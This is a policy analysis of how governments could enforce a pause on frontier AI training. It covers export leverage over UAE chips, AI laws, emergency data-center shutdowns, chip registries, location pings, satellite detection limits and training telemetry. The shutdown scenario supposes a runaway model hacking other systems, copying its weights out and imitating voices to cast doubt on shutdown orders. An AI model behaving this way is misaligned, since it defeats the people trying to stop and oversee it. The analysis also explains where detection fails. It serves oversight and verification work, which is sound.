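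A July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), went further by letting the UAE government, G42, G42's cloud company Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the country without a license. The eight include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Permission for G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies or get a new approval. Other recipients need a license, even to receive chips that are already in the UAE.

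The rule does not let American officials switch off a chip after delivery, so their leverage is over future shipments. That could work well in a pause of several years, because a country that wants to keep up needs new chips every year. It does almost nothing in an emergency, because threatening to withhold future chips will not stop the ones already running.

The United States claims some control over how chips are used after they are sold. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), the Commerce Department has held since May 2025 that Americans may need a license to support AI training for a Chinese company if they know the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. No similar rule exists yet for training above a pause's limit, but one could force American engineers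 and software suppliers to stop supporting a site.

G42 has also offered to let Washington monitor its American chips through a "common operating picture", which would verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized, and would use cryptography to track the work they do. It is unclear how much of this system exists. In April 2026, the State Department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). A later page, UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, describes the system as a pilot and quotes the American official Jacob Helberg calling it voluntary. If it works, it could show Washington within minutes that the chips had stopped, but it would not stop them.

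G42 may concede ownership next. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A sale would make the operator of Abu Dhabi's chips an American company, so Washington could give it orders directly instead of bargaining over licenses, although the buildings, guards and power lines would still be in Abu Dhabi.

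This leverage is hard to replicate elsewhere. Covington notes that most countries outside a few restricted groups can generally receive advanced chips without a license, so the US government has no license to revoke for a data center in Finland, for example, unless it writes a new rule. The agency that enforces the existing rules may struggle to handle more, since its head has called enforcement understaffed, according to the headline of The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

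Using this leverage could also weaken it. *Global Compute and National Security*, published in 2025 by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the country that supplies the world's compute will have critical leverage over the rules for using it. But it warns that worries about depending on American technology may push buyers towards other suppliers. A shutdown order would probably confirm those worries, so Washington might be able to use this power only once.

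### Laws that follow the developer

Some AI laws apply to the developer wherever its chips are. None of the main ones lets an official stop a data center.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to authorizing such an order. It binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and it places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce the model's risks and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

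If the European Commission ordered a model withdrawn, the company would have to stop selling it in Europe but could use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. The EU AI Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a training run in Texas could finish without violating the act, even if the Commission were sure the resulting model would be dangerous. Losing European customers might persuade a company to stop, but that would take months.

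Three American states regulate large developers by the size of their models and their revenue, not by the location of their chips. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The states enforce these duties with penalties. Officials could receive information under these laws that leads to a shutdown, but somebody else would have to order it.

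An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

In October 2026, the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what is probably the same amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Further regulations would have to set the details. The government appears to want powers to investigate AI companies abroad, although it rejected a power to shut down data centers in Britain a month earlier.

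### What an American president could do today

The United States hosts most of the world's AI chips, so its domestic powers matter more than anyone else's. No federal law expressly lets an official shut down an American company's data center because a model in it is dangerous. Lawmakers have proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". In the meantime, a president would have to stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes:

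- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. It could reach a Chinese tenant much more easily than an American company's own model.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first. Officials might claim a site's chips for defense work and so displace a training run, but the chips would stay on.
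- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication in a war or under threat of one. It might cover a data center's network links, though nobody has tested this.

Shah and Feldman cite a case from 2024, when the US government closed a data site in Wyoming that had Chinese owners and stood close to a base for nuclear missiles. Closing an American-owned site would be harder, because officials couldn't use the government's power to review foreign investment, as they did in Wyoming. Even in that case, President Biden's order gave the owners 120 days to sell the land.

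The Commerce Department's order that Anthropic suspend its strongest systems is a more useful precedent, because the company complied. That suggests a large American developer would comply with a similar order before contesting it. But the order applied to particular models, and the data centers could continue other work.

### An emergency shutdown in three places

Suppose a model starts breaking into other computer systems and its developer cannot control it. Somebody has to decide to stop it, reach the operator, cut the network and the power, and make sure the chips are off. The people who do this differ from place to place. The Chinese example below is a site owned by a state company such as China Telecom.

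| Step | Abilene, Texas | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | State-owned site, Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | OpenAI or Oracle, voluntarily; otherwise the president | The UAE's leaders; Washington can separately order the American operators | China's leaders |
| Receive the order | Oracle, which owns the chips, and OpenAI, which uses them | OpenAI and Oracle for the chips, G42 for the buildings | The company's managers |
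| Cut network and power | The companies' engineers, then the utility | The companies' engineers, then a state utility | The company's engineers, then a state grid company |
| Confirm | Federal officials at the site, with power meters | Emirati officials, American staff and perhaps G42's monitoring system | Chinese officials; other countries have satellites and spies |

Engineers should cut the network connection first, to prevent the model from doing more damage outside the data center or sending a copy of itself elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3's weights, for example, take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can move in under ten minutes. The chips can still run without a network connection, so the engineers must then stop the jobs and open the circuit breakers.

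**Texas.** If OpenAI and Oracle agree that the danger is real, they could stop the work in minutes without waiting for the government. If they disagree with the government, its lawyers have to pick one of the imperfect laws above, and the companies can ask a judge to suspend the order. That could take days. The governor might act faster, since Texas governors can commandeer private property in a disaster. The night staff might also doubt that the order was genuine, and their doubt would be reasonable if the model could imitate a voice on the telephone. Sobel's amendment addresses that problem with secure channels and drills, but the United States requires nothing comparable. The utility would want to reduce the load in stages, because suddenly losing 800 MW of demand can destabilize a grid.

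Either the US or the UAE could probably stop the American-operated chips in Abu Dhabi without the other's help. The US would act through the companies' headquarters, and the UAE through its utility and police. That makes an accidental deadlock less likely than in most places. A pause would be harder to enforce if the UAE wanted to keep the chips running. It could guard the buildings, take over the controls and keep using G42's share of the chips, which no American company operates. It would also have a huge investment to protect. A revised plan would split the campus into smaller sites, so stopping it would take more orders. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the plan.

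**Inner Mongolia.** This shutdown might be the quickest of the three once China's leaders decided on it. The state owns the operator and the grid company, and a court is unlikely to intervene. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows the government to restrict communications in a chosen area during a major security incident. But local managers could delay the decision by being slow to report bad news to Beijing. Foreign governments can't order the operator to stop, and if the chips are Huawei's, they have no license to withdraw. They could only ask Beijing, which might suspect a trick to make China fall behind. If Beijing agreed, other countries would still want proof before switching off their own sites, and satellite images of cooling equipment are weak proof over a few hours. Verifying that the chips stay off for months is a separate problem for inspectors.

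### Power that the grid cannot cut

A utility often can't stop a data center by disconnecting it from the grid. Conventional data centers are built to survive blackouts, with batteries that take over at once and diesel generators that can run for a day or more.

Sites with on-site power are harder still to stop from outside, and Brookings notes that American developers are installing their own generation faster than those in most other major economies. A grid operator cannot shut off Abilene's gas turbines. The gas supplier could cut off their fuel, but it would need a separate order and may serve other customers through the same pipe. A site with solar panels and batteries, like the one planned in Croatia, has no fuel supply to cut.

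A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new data centers above a certain size to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when the state is short of electricity. This equipment would be useful in an AI emergency, but the law covers only power shortages, and a disconnected site could keep running on its own generators.

To shut down a data center, someone has to open the breakers on site. If the operator cooperates, that takes minutes. If it refuses, police have to reach a remote site, get in, and find the right breakers among hundreds, preferably with an engineer who knows the building. A government that wants to stop a data center within hours needs the wiring plans beforehand.

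### Copies in other places

Switching off a data center leaves the model weights on its disks, ready for use when the power returns, and the developer normally has copies at other sites. Anthropic uses Amazon's site in Indiana and SpaceXAI's in Tennessee, so stopping one of its models could mean reaching at least two operators. It makes sense to call the developer first, because it knows where its models run and can often withdraw them everywhere at once. Orders to individual data centers would then be for when the developer refuses or has lost control.

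That works only if the government knows which data centers to contact. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI models, but Shah and Feldman describe the effort as effectively abandoned. Without such records, officials in an emergency would depend on the developer's own list of data centers, which would not include rented servers to which a model had copied itself. Such a copy needs so few chips that a cloud company may have no reason to notice it.

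## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

Officials can enforce a pause only at data centers they know about, so they also need a way to find the others. They can count chips as they leave the factory and track each one to its destination. This can work for clusters of any size, but it requires access to companies' records. Officials can also look for the buildings in satellite images, which requires no one's permission but, on present evidence, is unreliable for sites below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

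### From the factory to the data center

Almost all of the most advanced AI chips pass through the same few companies. TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines to make the processors that Nvidia, Google and others design. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts processors and memory side by side in one package, using a process called CoWoS. Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the packages into machines, which cloud companies and AI developers buy.

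Inspectors could count at several of these steps and compare the results. A hundred thousand finished chips require a matching number of processors and a known amount of memory, so anyone hiding chips would need false records at several companies in different countries. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even if simpler chips made a secret factory possible, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

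A registry would list each chip by serial number, starting at the factory. Companies would update the entry whenever they test the chip, package it, build it into a server, sell it or install it at a declared site. An inspector at the site could then check the chips' serial numbers against the registry. If a chip were missing, its last registered owner would have to explain where it went.

If the registry opened in January 2027, it would have no entries for the roughly 40 million or more H100-equivalents already sold, unless owners declared them or inspectors reconstructed the sales from old invoices. A hidden cluster would need only a tiny part of that stock, so the missing entries would matter even though, at current growth rates, the chips sold in 2027 would outnumber all the older ones.

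China's own chip production is another gap in the count. Huawei should make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, but outsiders can only estimate this from analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group and assumes that Huawei sells everything it makes. If Huawei makes 5 percent more than estimated, the count will miss 44,000 H100-equivalents. A much more accurate count would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

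Counting chips at the factory also doesn't reveal who the real customer is. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, although US rules barred it from buying them. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but it lacked reliable information about the buyers.

### What the books show today

No government has a registry like this. The nearest public substitute is Epoch AI's estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. The estimate covers sales to the end of 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten used it to calculate how much compute is unaccounted for.

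| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch can name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.1 million | 6% |
| All others | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

The first row is close to the sum of Epoch's estimates for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips), owned about 850,000 H100-equivalents.

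Most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the other two rows are not hidden. Epoch thinks dozens of smaller neoclouds may own the majority of the Nvidia chips it can't assign. Many others belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote to build up domestic computing. These projects accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main sources. Tesla had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, which Epoch puts in the last row only to keep its charts simple. These owners would probably declare their chips if the law required it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave something like a million unexplained, though that figure is a judgment and not a count.

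The first row is also less certain than it looks, because Epoch did not track individual chips. For most of the large companies, it started from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, divided that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checked the results against the companies' spending on equipment. It had better evidence for CoreWeave, which disclosed that it ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 MW. An error of 1 percent in the 15.7 million would be 157,000 H100-equivalents, about twice the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. The estimate is good enough to show which companies matter, but it doesn't give the chips' locations, and inspectors would need serial numbers.

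### Chips that have gone missing

Since October 2022, US export rules have restricted sales of the best American chips to China, creating an unplanned test of how well anyone can keep track of chips. Buyers there have paid up to about twice the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the publicly alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a student and six older chips, while two companies account for almost nine tenths of the total.

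US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. Epoch converts the full amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were newer models. An indictment unsealed on December 8, 2026, accuses a Chinese electronics executive who worked on Megaspeed's behalf of conspiring to divert servers to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). These are still allegations, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

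The Megaspeed case shows the value and limits of a registry. Comparing the import records with an inventory exposed the gap but could not show where the chips had gone. By then, they may have been running elsewhere for months.

Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways. It first scaled up the known cases by assuming that they represent about a quarter of all diversion, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000. This second method built on earlier work by CNAS (2025), whose median for 2024 alone was about 140,000 chips. Blending the two methods gives Epoch's estimate of 660,000, or about a fifth of the "all others" row if none of the smuggled chips came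 from the companies that Epoch can name. The agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, but they share some cases, and both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling.

Trade statistics are another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. Countries often record the same trade differently, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

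Records can also reveal chip purchases too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts.

Smugglers have been relatively easy to study because many of them advertise. Selling the restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, and in 2024 reporters found dozens of dealers on online marketplaces. A government secretly stockpiling chips to break a pause would not need to advertise. Outsiders therefore probably detect a larger share of smuggling today than they would of a state's secret program.

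### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be. To check where it actually is without sending an inspector, regulators could use the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time t, the chip can be no farther away than

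d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of the server. The real distance must be shorter, since signals in fiber travel at about two thirds of that speed. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may just be busy. With enough servers in the right places, the method can confirm that a chip is in or near Singapore, for example, and so not in Beijing.

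*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, concluded that regulators could verify chip locations with software alone, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. CSET considers a centralized ping system the most practical option if inspectors follow up on suspicious results, but it calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. It wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Under a treaty, an international inspectorate could do both.

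One known weakness is that a person with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key, and another machine could then answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. They re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

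A more basic limit is that location checks only work when a chip is online. Anyone hiding a cluster could leave it unconnected, and the only sign would be that its chips didn't respond. Chips also stop responding when they break, sit in a warehouse or lose their connection. If this happened to one in a thousand of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is making in 2026, inspectors would have 5,900 cases to investigate from that year's production alone. Location checks can narrow the search, but someone still has to visit and ask to see the chip.

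Adoption of location verification now depends partly on the US Congress. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. The company already offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across several sites and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia says it worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products, according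 to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The bill is close to passing. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the chip measures were not yet law in early December.

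If the committee's version survives, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. It may choose pings or settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training but is right about this. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits so that sites have less time to hide material.

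A much larger gap for enforcing a pause is that the bill covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, while nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute is inside the country. The bill would help the US government monitor chips in other countries but give those countries no way to check chips in the United States. China is unlikely to accept that as the basis for a treaty, though both sides could use the same technology to check each other's chips.

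### Finding data centers from outside

Epoch AI's database is the best public evidence of what outsiders can find without inspectors or secret intelligence. Epoch's searches usually start with a news story, company announcement or social media post. After a newspaper reported on new Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, the team searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with Amazon's site in Indiana. The team also finds some data centers by accident, as it did with Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

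From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, but Epoch AI looks for a combination of features that a warehouse doesn't have:

- rows of cooling units with large fans, on the roof or beside the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, lined up along the walls
- an electrical substation nearby

Permits often provide details about data centers. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Researchers sometimes use thermal images from drones to determine whether a site is running.

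Cooling equipment gives the best estimate of size when nobody has disclosed the number of chips. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its dimensions, and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

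The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these measurements, the model calculates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

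144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW,

within 1 percent of the estimate from the image. This is the capacity of the cooling system, which lies between the IT power and the total power of the building. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT power must be between about 175 and 210 MW.

Omaha is one of only two cases where Epoch knew the actual cooling capacity, and the model matched both almost perfectly. In cases with other evidence, such as the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of these cases, so they are not an independent test. The method can also fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have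 no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database in November 2025 that initially covered 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of all the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. Thirteen months later, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the compute in operation worldwide. Comparing these percentages directly overstates the growth, because only 60 to 80 percent of delivered chips were running at the end of 2025. The first 13 sites probably held 20 to 25 percent of the compute in operation, so coverage roughly doubled in about a year. Even 30 percent, the low end of Epoch's range for the new figure, would be an increase.

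Epoch, a small research group, did this with commercial images and public documents. A government could add spy satellites, tax records, customs data and intercepted messages. But Epoch was mostly looking for companies that were not hiding, many of which publicize their data centers, in a country that puts permits online. Finding data centers in China is harder. Epoch's work on Horinger shows that satellites can find large Chinese sites in the open, but its search of the country's main data center hubs provides little evidence about sites elsewhere.

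### The smallest site a satellite can find

Cooling equipment makes a large AI site stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten compared what sites of three sizes would look like from above:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
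| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is suspicious. Cooling for a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

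The main test of this reasoning comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size. They base their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents on this result.

Four buildings are very little evidence for the 10 MW limit. The largest used 3.2 MW and two used only 0.5 MW. None fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Even for the smallest sites, a method that found half of them would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. The 10 MW limit describes what one public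 program could do in 2025, and better software could lower it.

Electricity records can help locate undeclared data centers. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a busy data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. But so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. A utility would easily notice a steady 10 MW load, but it would need other evidence to know that the customer was running AI chips. A 0.1 MW load would be hard to pick out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. Utilities would also have to share their data, which a cheating host state would be unlikely to allow.

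The number of sites to check also grows as the size threshold falls. *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that between 335 and 1,325 of the world's data centers were larger than 10 MW, while somewhere from 10,000 to 30,000 were larger than 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 MW within a year or two, but covering every site above 0.1 MW would take a far larger organization. Neither estimate includes chips in buildings that aren't identified as data centers.

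### Sites that somebody is hiding

All these results assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data center. If a government or company makes a serious effort to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider 100,000 difficult but not impossible to conceal. This range is even less certain than the 10 MW limit, and they describe active concealment as "under-investigated". They don't know how small a site intelligence agencies could find, because the agencies don't publish this.

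Chip accounting and satellites are more useful together than separately. If about a million H100-equivalents are unexplained, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, that limits the total compute that could be hidden. A single site with all of them would use roughly a gigawatt and be as large as Stargate Abilene, so satellites would almost certainly find it. Both methods could still miss ten sites with 100,000 each, or a hundred with 10,000 each.

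Aircraft can photograph a building in more detail than satellites and from the side, but they need permission to fly over it, and the government most able to hide a large site can refuse. A treaty could require that permission. Inspectors can also use old satellite images, and the free ones Epoch uses let anyone trace a building's construction month by month. A state that decided to cheat after signing would therefore have to use chips and buildings that left no trace before the treaty, or build new ones while others were watching.

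### How large a hidden site would have to be

How much the detection limit matters depends on the limit on training. One H100-equivalent performs up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform

10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is four times as large, so it would need 40,000 H100-equivalents for a year. The table applies the same calculation to each of the limits in the detailed proposals for a ban, using the rule of thumb of 1 MW per thousand H100-equivalents.

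| Limit on a training run | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year | Power | Share of all AI compute sold by end of 2025 | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 40,000 | 40 MW | 0.2% | 160,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 400 | 0.4 MW | 0.002% | 1,600 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 | 0.04 MW | 0.0002% | 160 |

Satellites can help enforce only the highest of these limits. A 40 MW site is four times as large as the smallest that Clymer's program reliably found, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a hidden site of that size would be missed. A violator who stayed under 10 MW would need about four years to finish, by which time the chips and methods would be badly out of date. Finishing in three months would require a site larger than any that Koopmanschap and Barten consider easy to miss.

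At 10²⁵ FLOP, the hidden site would have fifty servers and need about as much cooling as a small hotel. At 10²⁴, it would have five servers, which fit in a room and would have cost about $1.25 million at 2025 prices. No satellite or power company could pick out either site. Enforcement would depend on chip accounting and on reports from people who know about the site.

Chips aren't currently tracked precisely enough to enforce any of the limits. The chips missing from Megaspeed alone could complete nearly three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Several of the smaller smuggling cases on Epoch's list involved about 2,000 chips or more, at least five times what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires. A registry would have to account for all but one chip in 500 to enforce the highest limit, and all but one in 500,000 to enforce the lowest. One in 500 is probably achievable for new chips if factories, server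 makers and customers all cooperate, but an inventory that includes old, broken and resold equipment is unlikely to be accurate to one in 500,000.

Informants could make up some of the difference. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower program to stop chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Informants are most useful against large projects, because a 40 MW site needs builders, electricians, network engineers and researchers, and one of them may talk. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and two or three loyal engineers could look after five servers.

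The lowest limit can still work even if inspectors miss small violations, as long as they catch the large ones and a dangerous model still needs a large site. Someone who secretly trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP would break MIRI's draft treaty, but the model would be much weaker than those already in use. Repeating Grok 4's training run in a year would take about 20,000 H100-equivalents and 20 MW, which is above the satellite limit.

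## Checking that declared data centers keep to the limit

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what operators are using them for. Most proposals for a pause let people keep using existing models, so a running chip would not by itself be a violation, as it would be under a ban on all AI work. Most chips that run models can also train them, so an operator could declare that a data center only runs existing models and then train a banned one there.

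Training leaves physical traces. Training and inference both start with a forward pass, in which the chips calculate the model's output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then an update that applies those changes. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that the backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Chips that train a model together also have to exchange far more data than chips that only run it. After each update, the weights no longer match those of the model the operator declared.

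### When the chips are switched off

The simplest limit to check is a complete shutdown. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors confirm, in person or by another approved method, that switched-off chips stay off. Inspectors could lock the circuit breakers open, install cameras and power meters, and count the chips regularly so that nobody moves them to another building.

A power meter is much more useful at a site that should be off than at one that is allowed to run. A thousand H100s in their servers draw about 1.3 MW and could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. Inspectors would notice that draw at once if a site with 100,000 H100s was supposed to be off. If the site is running, 1.3 MW is only 1 percent of the load, and normal changes in workload could hide it.

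A complete shutdown needs no new technology and exposes no code or weights, but it stops the data centers' work, including services that people depend on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore treats it as a measure for emergencies or transitions. The other methods are meant to let permitted work continue.

### Inspectors and cameras

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, rates on-site inspection as usable now but warns that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras can fill some of the gaps between visits by showing whether anyone has added or removed chips or changed the cables. American and Soviet inspectors kept a similar permanent watch at the gates of missile plants.

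Cameras cannot show what a chip is calculating. Inspectors have to read code, job records and staff messages to find out, as in Whole-Lab Inspection, and this exposes a company's most valuable secrets. As a compromise, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read an approved job's code once while recording the chips' power use, and later check only that power use still follows the same pattern. The operator would reveal its code only briefly, but would have to do so again whenever it changed the model or software enough to alter the pattern.

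The review also cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. They call this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Measuring power

Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine types of chip. They built a program that recognizes training from the readings alone, without access to the model or its data. It classified 98.2 percent of 30-second samples correctly and wrongly flagged 3 percent of those that contained no training.

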